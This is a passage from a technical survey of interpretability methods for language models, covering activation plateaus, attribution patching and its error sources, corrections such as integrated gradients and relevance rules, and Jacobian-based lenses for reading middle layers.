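In the example, the Jacobian is 0.034 at both ends, but it is above 4 near the middle, and the average is 1.

### How the layers build a boundary

In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found this gradual sharpening in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They moved from one prompt's activation to another's and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer made the flat parts flatter and the boundary steeper. The sharpening depended mostly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

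To find out which part of a layer caused the plateaus, they held the output of one kind of block constant at its average over the whole path. This removed the plateaus when applied to the feed-forward blocks but changed the curves only slightly when applied to the attention blocks. A version of GPT-2 Large without normalization had almost the same plateaus as the original, so they don't require normalization. However, that model had been trained with normalization before other researchers removed it.

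Shinkle and Heimersheim also computed the Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks along the path. The overall size of the Jacobians rose sharply at the boundary, where the activations changed fastest. More units also switched on or off there, as expected from the image classifiers in which the boundaries between linear regions gather near the decision boundary. They show these results for one example pair with a boundary and one without, so it is unclear how typical the pattern is.

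In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement over blocks of a few layers in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping the activation's length constant, and recorded how fast the output moved. This speed is the factor by which the Jacobian stretches a small step along the circle. It was low around real activations and peaked about 90° away on either side.

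On a circle through two real activations, the speed typically peaked between them. Circles through two artificial activations with realistic statistics usually had no such peak, and both activations lay in the same low-speed area. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an area under the ROC curve between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some of these experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except a start-of-text marker to isolate the feed-forward blocks.

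They describe the low-speed areas as attracting basins. But the speeds are low only relative to the rest of the circle, so a perturbation in a basin could still grow in absolute terms. Each circle also covers only two of thousands of dimensions. Real activations can therefore lie in a basin along most paths and still have a few directions in which small perturbations grow several hundredfold, as measured across all of Llama's layers.

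The basins do predict some effects of steering. Finlayson and colleagues added a vector from the average activation of English text to that of Chinese text, at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Along this direction, they found one basin in which the model continued in English and another in which it continued in Chinese. They chose the vector's strength separately for each token, so that the activation reached the point of lowest speed in the Chinese basin. On text unlike that used for tuning, this reduced the share of non-Chinese tokens from 8.2% with the best fixed strength to 6.6%, and raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%.

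The modest improvement comes from using derivatives at many points instead of one. If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to the next, its effect should not be proportional to the length of the steering vector. A vector that is too short has little effect, and one that is too long can overshoot.

### Does superposition explain the plateaus?

Heimersheim and Mendel ran their experiments to test a theory about how networks store information. Many researchers think a model represents features, such as "this text is in French", as directions in activation space. A space of 768 dimensions, like that of GPT-2 small, can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A model can store more features than this if their directions are not quite perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Each active feature then produces a small false reading on many others, which is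 called interference.

If feature directions in a 768-dimensional space are random and 100 equally strong features are active, the false reading on an inactive feature is typically about √(100/768) ≈ 0.36 times the reading on an active one. These errors would build up across layers unless the network removed them. It could do so by treating a feature as absent when its reading is below a threshold, which would produce plateaus. A random perturbation spreads over thousands of features and leaves each one below its threshold, whereas a perturbation along a single feature crosses that feature's threshold at a smaller size.

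Plateaus alone are weak evidence for this theory. In a comment on the first report, a reader objected that superposition is not needed to explain them, because later layers read only some directions and a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to all of them. Heimersheim replied that the results still require some form of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition predicts. The objection explains why random perturbations have little effect, but not why the strength of GPT-2's response to them differed between real and artificial activations. A network that read fixed directions without thresholds would respond equally strongly at both.

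A more direct test gave a negative result. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a small number of components, called latents, which many researchers treat as estimates of a model's features. If the latents are good estimates, an artificial activation made from a realistic set of them should have a plateau, as Heimersheim and Mendel predicted. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built such activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) and found that they lacked the plateaus of real ones. Either the latents are poor estimates of the features, or a realistic combination of features is not enough to produce a plateau.

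Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models treat feature directions differently from mixtures of them. They took two directions and measured how far an activation must move along each one alone before the output changes by a set amount. They then did the same for mixtures. If x and y are the two parts of a mixture, each in units of the distance needed along that direction alone, they fit the edge of the plateau with the curve

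x^p + y^p = 1

At p = 2 the curve is a circle, and mixtures are as effective as the pure directions. At larger p the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture must be longer to have the same effect, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) for an even mixture. If each feature had its own threshold and the features did not interact, p would be infinite and the factor would be 1.41.

The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, with the perturbation at layer 2 and the measurement at the second-to-last layer.

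| Directions | Median p | Extra length needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions found by searching for large effects | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 1.97 | −0.5% |

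Each pair of contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", differed in one concept. The result for this type of direction also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and for other layers and measures of the effect. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the directions away from the concepts, p fell towards 2.

The shape of the edge is also evidence about linearity. In a linear network, the squared length of the effect is a quadratic function of the perturbation, so the edge is always an ellipse, and no single Jacobian can reproduce an edge of another shape. The ellipse for a single pair of directions may be tilted, which can push the fitted p above or below 2, but tilt gives no obvious reason for a median of 2.3 over 318 pairs. A value of 2 for the control directions does not prove linearity, because the edge is a circle whenever the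 effect depends only on the perturbation's length, even if that dependence is nonlinear.

The preference for features is real but small. If the same formula holds for mixtures of 100 features, a p of 2.3 means that such a mixture must be only about 35% longer than a pure feature. If each feature had its own independent threshold, the mixture would have to be ten times as long. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true p to be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

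In preliminary work, they also searched for features by looking for directions with a high p, but found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They also point out a rival explanation, in which real activations lie on a curved surface and the layers pull stray activations back towards it. This would produce plateaus with or without superposition. The evidence so far supports some mechanism that suppresses small deviations and slightly favours meaningful directions, but does not establish whether interference is the reason for it.

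### Layers that partly cancel the one before

Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, which looks like another candidate for such a mechanism. The pattern appears in five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and is strongest in the first two thirds of each model. Layers further apart do not oppose each other on average. The opposition is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%.

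However, it cannot be the general cause of plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel discovered plateaus, or in Phi, where Janiak and colleagues saw similar behaviour. The two also differ mathematically. A layer that removes the same fraction of every perturbation is linear, so a Jacobian captures it perfectly, and it slows growth without creating an edge. A plateau with an edge requires layers that remove a larger fraction of small perturbations than of large ones.

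Patrawala and colleagues computed the Jacobian of a layer's output, excluding the skip connection, and averaged it with its transpose. A negative eigenvalue of the resulting matrix means that the layer's response to a small perturbation along that eigenvector points at least partly against the perturbation. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, compared with about half expected in a layer with random weights.

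A perturbation can grow even when the eigenvalue is negative, because the response can also have a part perpendicular to the perturbation. For example, if a perturbation of length 1 produces a response of −0.3 along its own direction and 1 perpendicular to it, adding the response to the perturbation gives a new length of √(0.7² + 1²) ≈ 1.22. The count of negative eigenvalues therefore does not contradict the growth that other researchers measured in Llama.

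In pairs of layers with a clear correction, the next layer removes some parts of the earlier layer's output and strengthens others. For these pairs, Patrawala and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the 50 eigenvectors with the largest shares of the earlier layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Many eigenvalues were close to −1, where the next layer removes that part completely, and another group was around 0.5, where it strengthens that part by half. For pairs without a correction, most eigenvalues were near 0.

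### The linear prediction for a single layer

Patrawala and colleagues tested the accuracy of these Jacobians by adding a fraction α of the previous layer's output to the stream and comparing the next layer's response with the linear prediction. For α between about −0.1 and 0.1, the prediction error was around 5% of the change in the response. They used 46 Jacobians, all from pairs of layers with a correction, and tested each only along the direction of the previous layer's output.

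For a smooth layer, the relative error should shrink in proportion to the size of the perturbation. A steady 5% at small α suggests that something else, perhaps rounding, contributes to the error. The 5% is relative to the change in what the layer adds to the residual stream. The skip connection carries the perturbation forward without error, so the error is often a smaller share of the total change in the stream. It can be a larger share if the layer cancels most of the perturbation, because the total change is then small.

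How such errors add up across a model depends on their directions. Suppose every layer's response is half as long as the perturbation, so that a 5% error in the response is 2.5% of the perturbation's length, and that the perturbation and the errors keep their length through later layers. Over 32 layers, the total error is 2.5% · √32 ≈ 14% of the perturbation's length if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 2.5% · 32 = 80% if they all point the same way. The gradual sharpening of plateaus suggests that the errors reinforce each other along at least some paths.

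Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, derive a bound that adds up the errors of all layers. They follow the deviation of an activation from a reference path through the layers and assume that the remainder of layer i is at most ½·L_i·s_i², where s_i is the size of the deviation there and L_i limits the layer's curvature. The deviation at layer k is then at most

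(amplified initial deviation) + sum over earlier layers i of (amplification from layer i + 1 to k) · (½·L_i·s_i² + e_i)

The term e_i is needed because the reference path consists of activations averaged over many prompts, and the model would not follow it exactly. Apart from this term, the bound has the same structure as the sum of errors in the scalar model with a·h + b·h².

The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but a controller measured the deviation at each layer and pushed the activation back towards the reference path. This feedback limits the growth of both the deviation and the errors, and the amplification factors in the bound include it. Skifstad and colleagues also estimated each L_i as the largest value they observed in sampled runs of the same kind, so it is not surprising that the bound held. The test does not show how far an activation can move before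 the linear prediction fails in a model without a controller.

They also tested whether a layer's Jacobian is similar at different inputs. The linear prediction would be exact for a step between two activations if the Jacobian were the same everywhere between them. They computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the directions in which the outputs stretch most, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated inputs, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

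Even with a similarity of 1, the linear prediction could have large errors. The measure compares only output directions, so two Jacobians can score 1 even if they respond to perpendicular perturbations. One would then predict no effect from a perturbation for which the other predicts a large effect. The measure also ignores overall size, so a Jacobian and the same matrix multiplied by ten score 1. Finally, the comparison used real prompts, whose activations tend to lie on plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim found a jump in the size of the Jacobian between such activations, in a region this comparison did not cover.

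## Estimating the effect of activation patching from gradients

Activation patching replaces one real activation with another, so the researcher cannot shrink the perturbation until a linear prediction becomes accurate. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using the linear prediction anyway because it takes much less computation. Comparing its estimates with the results of actual patches directly tests linear prediction in language models.

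In Nanda's example, GPT-2 small reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". To find out where the model keeps track of the names, one copies the activation of a single component from the first run into the second and records how the measure changes. The component might be an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. Attribution patching estimates the change as

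estimated effect = (copied activation − original activation) · (gradient of the output measure at the original activation)

The gradient estimate needs two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients for all components. Actual patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Nanda estimates that the gradient method reduces computation about 30,000-fold for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy use the same three passes to estimate the effects of connections between components.

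### Small patches and large ones

Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first feed-forward block. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in several models. The table gives the median relative errors when one token of the prompt changes at random. A neuron here is a single unit of a feed-forward block.

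| Patched activation | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Pythia-2.8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 5.1% | 4.1% | – |
| Neuron, after its activation function | – | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 32.8% | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 42.1% | 45.4% | – |

Even smaller patches give better estimates. Zhang and Wang patched single latents of a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 small, about 2,500 in each of two layers, and the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher.

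Many researchers only need to know which components matter most, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared rankings in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the most important components by testing them with real patches in order of estimated importance. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, but it missed a small minority of important components, which they traced to saturation and cancellation.

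### Does the error rise with the number of layers?

If growth were the main source of error, patches in early layers should have the largest errors, because they pass through the most layers. Deeper models should also have larger errors than shallow ones. Most measurements do not fit these predictions.

The two rows for neurons in the table are the clearest evidence. Patching a neuron before its activation function rather than after it raises the median error from about 4% to 35%. The activation function is the only difference, since the perturbation passes through the same later layers in both cases. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, the perturbation passes through only the final normalization and the conversion to logits. Yet patching neurons there before the activation function still gives an error of 33% when the output measure is a single logit.

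Zhang and Wang nevertheless conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network and not from the patched component. One of their reasons is that a correction based on the curvature of the neuron's own activation function made the estimates far worse. They write this correction as ½·f″(z)·δ², where f is the activation function, z the neuron's input and δ the patch. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the output measure M is

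M′·f″(z) + M″·f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are its derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The correction omits the factor M′, so it would fail even if the activation function were the only nonlinear operation in the network. For attention heads, whose outputs go straight into the residual stream, the error does have to come from later operations.

Among models tested on the same task, the error shows no clear trend with depth either. For the five most important heads in indirect object identification, Zhang and Wang report an average error, as a share of the range of true effects, of 18% in GPT-2 small (12 layers), 17% in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers), 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) and 20% in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers).

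*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between estimated and true effects for the same task in eight models. The table lists the correlations by model depth.

| Model | Layers | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
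| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 24 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Gemma2-2B | 26 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The attention and feed-forward results for GPT-2 large fit the growth argument, but its residual stream result does not. The two Pythia models have similar residual stream and feed-forward correlations, although one has four times as many layers. The estimates are much worse for Qwen2-7B than for Qwen2-0.5B, which has only four fewer layers, so something other than depth must make large models harder to estimate. A single badly estimated component, such as the first feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, can also make a correlation fall sharply.

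Within a single model, the estimates are often worse in middle or late layers than in the earliest ones. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured the ratio of the second-order term, which the gradient leaves out, to the estimate. Among heads with large effects, this ratio was highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports results that contradict the growth argument even more clearly in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and true effects was only 0.09. For most types of perturbation, the estimates were reasonably good in the early layers and increasingly too small in the later ones.

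Results from GPT-2 small give some support for an effect of depth. Zhang and Wang estimated how fast the second derivatives change along a patch, and their median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. However, this quantity bounds the error left after a second-order correction, not the error of attribution patching itself, and it showed no such trend in Gemma-2-2B.

The error also tends to come from a few components. In a small test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that the estimates for the same components were wrong from prompt to prompt. This suggests that particular operations cause much of the error.

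### Saturation

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. At z = 6 its slope is only 0.0025. If a patch moves z from 6 to −6, the gradient gives an estimated change of −0.030, but the output falls by 0.995, about 34 times as much. A single operation can therefore cause a large error even if the perturbation does not grow across layers.

Attention contains such sigmoids. A head compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. In one test on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components with low estimates were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights.

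The gradient can also overestimate an effect if a patch moves a unit from the steep part of its curve to the flat part, as in the earlier tanh example. Overestimates do less harm in practice than underestimates. Researchers usually check the highest-ranked components with real patches, which exposes overestimates but misses any important component with a very low estimate.

Kramár and colleagues correct for softmax saturation by computing the softmax exactly. For queries, they combine the queries from one prompt with the keys from the other and calculate the new attention weights. They then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the weights. In the sigmoid example, this replaces the predicted −0.030 with the true −0.995 before any linear approximation. Keys require a little more algebra, but the whole correction takes less compute than two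 extra forward passes. It only corrects for saturation in the patched head's own softmax, and the method still linearizes later softmaxes and the activation functions of neurons.

How often saturated attention matters depends on the patch. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only when its score rises by about ln(1/α), or 6 for a weight of 0.0025. In its experiments, patches that replaced a whole activation kept 90% of their effect when the attention weights were frozen, so most of the effect did not depend on changes in attention.

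### Effects that cancel

A component affects the output directly, through the skip connections, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 and a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Errors this large can occur when layers oppose each other, and Patrawala and colleagues found such opposition in five model families.

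To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and then average the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. Dividing the sum, 1.10, by 11 (one less than the number of layers, to make up for the zero) gives 0.10.

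The match with the true effect is a coincidence, since the same calculation gives 0.04 with 36 layers. The method raises the rank of components that the plain gradient would miss, but it does not reliably estimate the size of their effects and loses their sign. It requires one backward pass per layer, or about half that computation if one reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose ranks improved greatly. For two of them, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times the total effect, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, and the repair helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

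### Layer normalization under large patches

Normalization explains much of the error in gradient estimates of patching the residual stream. The simplest version divides a vector by its length, so its derivative ignores changes along the vector. If a patch replaces a vector of length 1 with another of length 1 at an angle θ to it, the linear prediction is off by 1 − cos θ. As a fraction of the true change, this error is half the distance between the two vectors. The error is therefore 5% when the patch moves the activation by 10% of its length, and 71% when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one.

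A single head contributes a small part of the residual stream, so patching it usually changes the direction of the stream vector only slightly, whereas patching the whole vector can change it a lot. Nanda had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for patches of the residual stream near the last layer, because little computation remains after that point, but normalization made them inaccurate.

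Nanda suggested treating the activation's length, which is the denominator in the normalization, as a constant during the backward pass, which adds almost no computation. If the old and new activations have the same length, this makes the prediction exact whatever the angle between them. If the patch only doubles the activation's length, the normalized activation doesn't change. The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but the version with a fixed denominator predicts that the normalized activation doubles. Kramár and colleagues calculate that fixing the denominator improves the estimate when the angle exceeds 60°, except for some unusually long activations, and often makes it worse for small patches.

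### Averaging gradients along the path

Each repair so far handles one operation. Integrated gradients handles all of them at once by averaging the gradient at several points between the original and the copied activation, since the average over the whole path gives the exact effect. The estimates below are for a sigmoid whose input changes from 6 to −6, with gradients taken at the midpoints of equal steps.

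| Number of points | Estimated change (true value −0.995) |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start only | −0.030 |
| 1 (the midpoint) | −3.000 |
| 2 | −0.542 |
| 5 | −1.005 |
| 10 | −0.995 |

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that for smooth functions, the error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps if one takes gradients at the midpoint of each step, but only to the number of steps if one takes them at the ends. A single midpoint can be enough for gentler curves than this sigmoid. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that estimates from gradients taken halfway along the patch came close to the true effect at the position where the model produces its answer.

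Averaging gradients over ten points to estimate the separate effect of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 days on one graphics processor for a whole task. Running the actual patches takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Averaging is therefore practical only if all components move along their paths together, which takes one forward and one backward pass per point. Each component's score then measures something slightly different from its separate effect, because it includes the component's interactions with the others.

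Zhang and Wang propose adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. This takes about three times as long as attribution patching. The correction cut the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for neurons before the activation function. The head in GPT-2 small that was 7th most important for identifying the indirect object ranked 27th with the plain gradient and 12th with the correction.

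A second-order term cannot fully correct the estimate when saturation is severe. In the sigmoid example, it changes the estimate from −0.030 to −0.21, which is still almost five times too small. The term can also overshoot, and in Pythia-410M it raised the error for the top heads in indirect object identification from 22% to 47%. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

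Integrated gradients did little better in this case, with an error of 17% from 10 points and 18% from 35. The error should approach zero with enough points, so either the output changes too abruptly along the path for 35 points to capture, as it might at the edge of a plateau, or the two calculations measure slightly different effects. Some of the error on prompts about facts may likewise have nothing to do with linear prediction. In the smaller models, the plain gradient had errors of 42% to 69% on these prompts, and integrated gradients with ten points reduced them only to 32% to 64%.

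### Replacing derivatives with propagation rules

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the single backward pass but replace the derivatives of certain operations with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For normalization, they treat the denominator as a constant, as Nanda suggested. For GELU, the activation function in GPT-2 and Pythia, they use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

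This ratio predicts the change exactly if the patch moves the unit's input to zero. When the input goes from 2 to 0, GELU falls by 1.95, as the ratio predicts, whereas the slope predicts a fall of 2.17. But the ratio still fails when the unit starts out saturated. When the input goes from −3 to 2, GELU rises by 1.96, but both the ratio and the slope predict a change close to zero.

Some newer models multiply two signals in their feed-forward blocks, which requires a third rule. If the signals are 2 and 3 and a patch sets both to zero, the product falls by 6, but the derivatives predict a fall of 3·2 + 2·3 = 12. The rule halves each contribution, which gives the correct fall of 6.

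With these changes, the correlation for feed-forward outputs rose from 0.01 to 0.96 in GPT-2 large and from 0.20 to 0.99 in GPT-2 small. For the residual stream in GPT-2 and Pythia, the correlations reached 0.85 to 0.97. In these two families, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed only the treatment of normalization and GELU and left the attention softmax unchanged. These two operations must have caused most of the lost correlation, because the patches still passed through the same number of layers. The correlation for attention outputs had less room to rise, and in GPT-2 small it fell slightly. In Qwen2-7B, the correlations improved but only to between 0.55 and 0.62.

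The method needs the same amount of compute as attribution patching, plus the work of choosing rules for each architecture. The new coefficients are more accurate here because the patches are large, but they are not derivatives, so the ordinary gradient is more accurate for a small enough perturbation.

### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

Zhang and colleagues leave the gradients unchanged and correct the estimates using a sample of real patches. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so the researchers patch some components and add the median error they find to the estimates for the rest. They also patch the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

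The gain is larger when effects are averaged over many prompts, because the estimate for each component tends to be wrong in the same way each time. For factual recall, corrections learned from separate prompts cut the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75% to 79%. It can take up to a few thousand prompts for the corrections to save more computation than the initial measurements use, and the corrections apply to only one task.

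Researchers can also use real patches to check how large an effect the gradient estimates may have missed. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of components and compare the results with and without each component that the estimates ranked low. They use the differences to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any low-ranked component.

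## Reading a middle layer through one linear map to the output

Attribution patching uses the gradient from one prompt to estimate the effect of one change. The Jacobian lens uses the same averaged Jacobian for every prompt and applies it to a whole activation instead of a change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which words the activations in a model's middle layers make it more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

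For each layer ℓ, they compute the Jacobian from the residual stream at position t to the residual stream after the last layer at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. They average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then do what the model does after its last layer:

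token scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h)

Here norm is the final normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a residual stream vector into a score for every token. The single matrix J_ℓ replaces all the layers after ℓ. Without J_ℓ, the formula is the logit lens, an older tool that treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer.

*J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24.

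### Two earlier linear maps

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. For each layer, they train a matrix and a constant vector so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every layer. The Jacobian lens, which uses the averaged Jacobian, was the worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens, which uses no per-layer matrix.

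However, a lens can predict the output well but reveal little about the activation. On a prompt where the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation. Its token directions there have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, and almost all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from its constant vector, which is the same for every input.

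Hernandez and colleagues, also in 2023, averaged Jacobians over a few examples to build a separate linear map for each relation. Their map for "plays instrument" turns the activation for "Miles Davis" into one for "trumpet". The averaged Jacobian underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by a constant factor, which can correct the size of a predicted change but not its direction. Activation plateaus could explain the underestimate, because Jacobians computed at real subjects would leave out the steep changes between them.

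*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that such maps worked best from layer 17, about halfway through the model, for 15 of 28 relations. The best layers for the rest ranged from 5 to 23. The last layers were never best, even though they have the fewest layers between them and the output. This may be because attention has already copied the relevant information to a later position by then, so a change at the subject's position no longer has much effect.

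### Multiplying a whole activation by a Jacobian

A whole activation is usually far too large for a Jacobian to predict its effect, and the averaged matrix may not resemble the Jacobian at that activation.

A transformer block normalizes its input, so doubling the input does not change what the block adds to the residual stream. Multiplying the exact Jacobian of a single block at h by h therefore gives only h, which leaves out everything the block adds. The averaged Jacobian mostly avoids this problem because it is computed from other activations, which point in other directions.

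The derivative does support a weaker interpretation. The final normalization discards the vector's length, so the lens ranks the tokens in the same order for h and for 0.001·h. The ranking describes which tokens the last layer would move towards, on average, if one added a tiny amount of h to the activations of other texts. It does not describe what h does at full size in its own text.

The normalization also limits how growth can affect the lens. As Philipp and colleagues showed for other networks, rescaling layers can change the size of a Jacobian without changing the model's predictions. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes that this rescaling also leaves the lens readout unchanged. A large averaged Jacobian therefore doesn't indicate an unreliable readout. Growth can distort a readout only if some directions grow more than others.

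### Do the directions matter to the model?

Each token has a lens vector, its row of the matrix W_U·J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues tested these vectors by changing activations along them and running the real layers. To replace "spider" with "ant", they swapped the activation's coordinates along the two tokens' lens vectors and left everything perpendicular to both unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

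They repeated this on 50 factual prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a broader test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. In most of the failures, the original concept's lens vector was only weakly active before the exchange.

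Any direction related to the concept could still have produced these results. Gurnee and colleagues therefore estimated the direction of each intermediate concept without the lens, by subtracting average activations, and split it into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, and exchanging it alone changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens directions in later layers.

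The interventions are good evidence that an averaged derivative can be used to find directions the model uses, even though the same matrix predicts the model's output poorly. They do not test the linear approximation, because the real layers still compute the answer.

An inaccurate lens vector probably does more harm in an intervention than in a readout. The intervention leaves part of the old concept in place and adds the error to the residual stream, while a readout only has to rank the right word near the top. Readouts also miss concepts that take several tokens to name, because the lens has no vectors for them. They are therefore more useful for suggesting what a model may be computing than for confirming it.

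To check how often the lens finds a known intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues used six sets of prompts. The Jacobian lens did better than the other two lenses on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The details of the average made little difference:

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| Holding attention weights fixed in the derivative | Similar readouts, sometimes larger effects when removing the directions |
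| Stopping one layer before the last | Slightly better at finding intermediate concepts |
| Using 10 texts instead of 1,000 | Slightly worse, but still better than the other lenses |
| Leaving out the first few tokens of each text | No meaningful improvement |

The first row suggests that the lens does not depend on how a perturbation changes the model's attention pattern. But the test counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so it could miss differences limited to the early layers.

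### What survives the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions an averaged Jacobian can detect at all. They take a perturbation v of length 1 at one position and look at the response in the last layer at each of the following positions, in many contexts. (They leave out the response at the same position, which Gurnee and colleagues include.) Three quantities describe the responses:

- a(v) is the average length of the response, over positions and contexts.
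- ρ_τ(v) measures consistency across positions. To compute it, average the response vectors over positions within each context, take the mean length of these averages and divide it by a(v).
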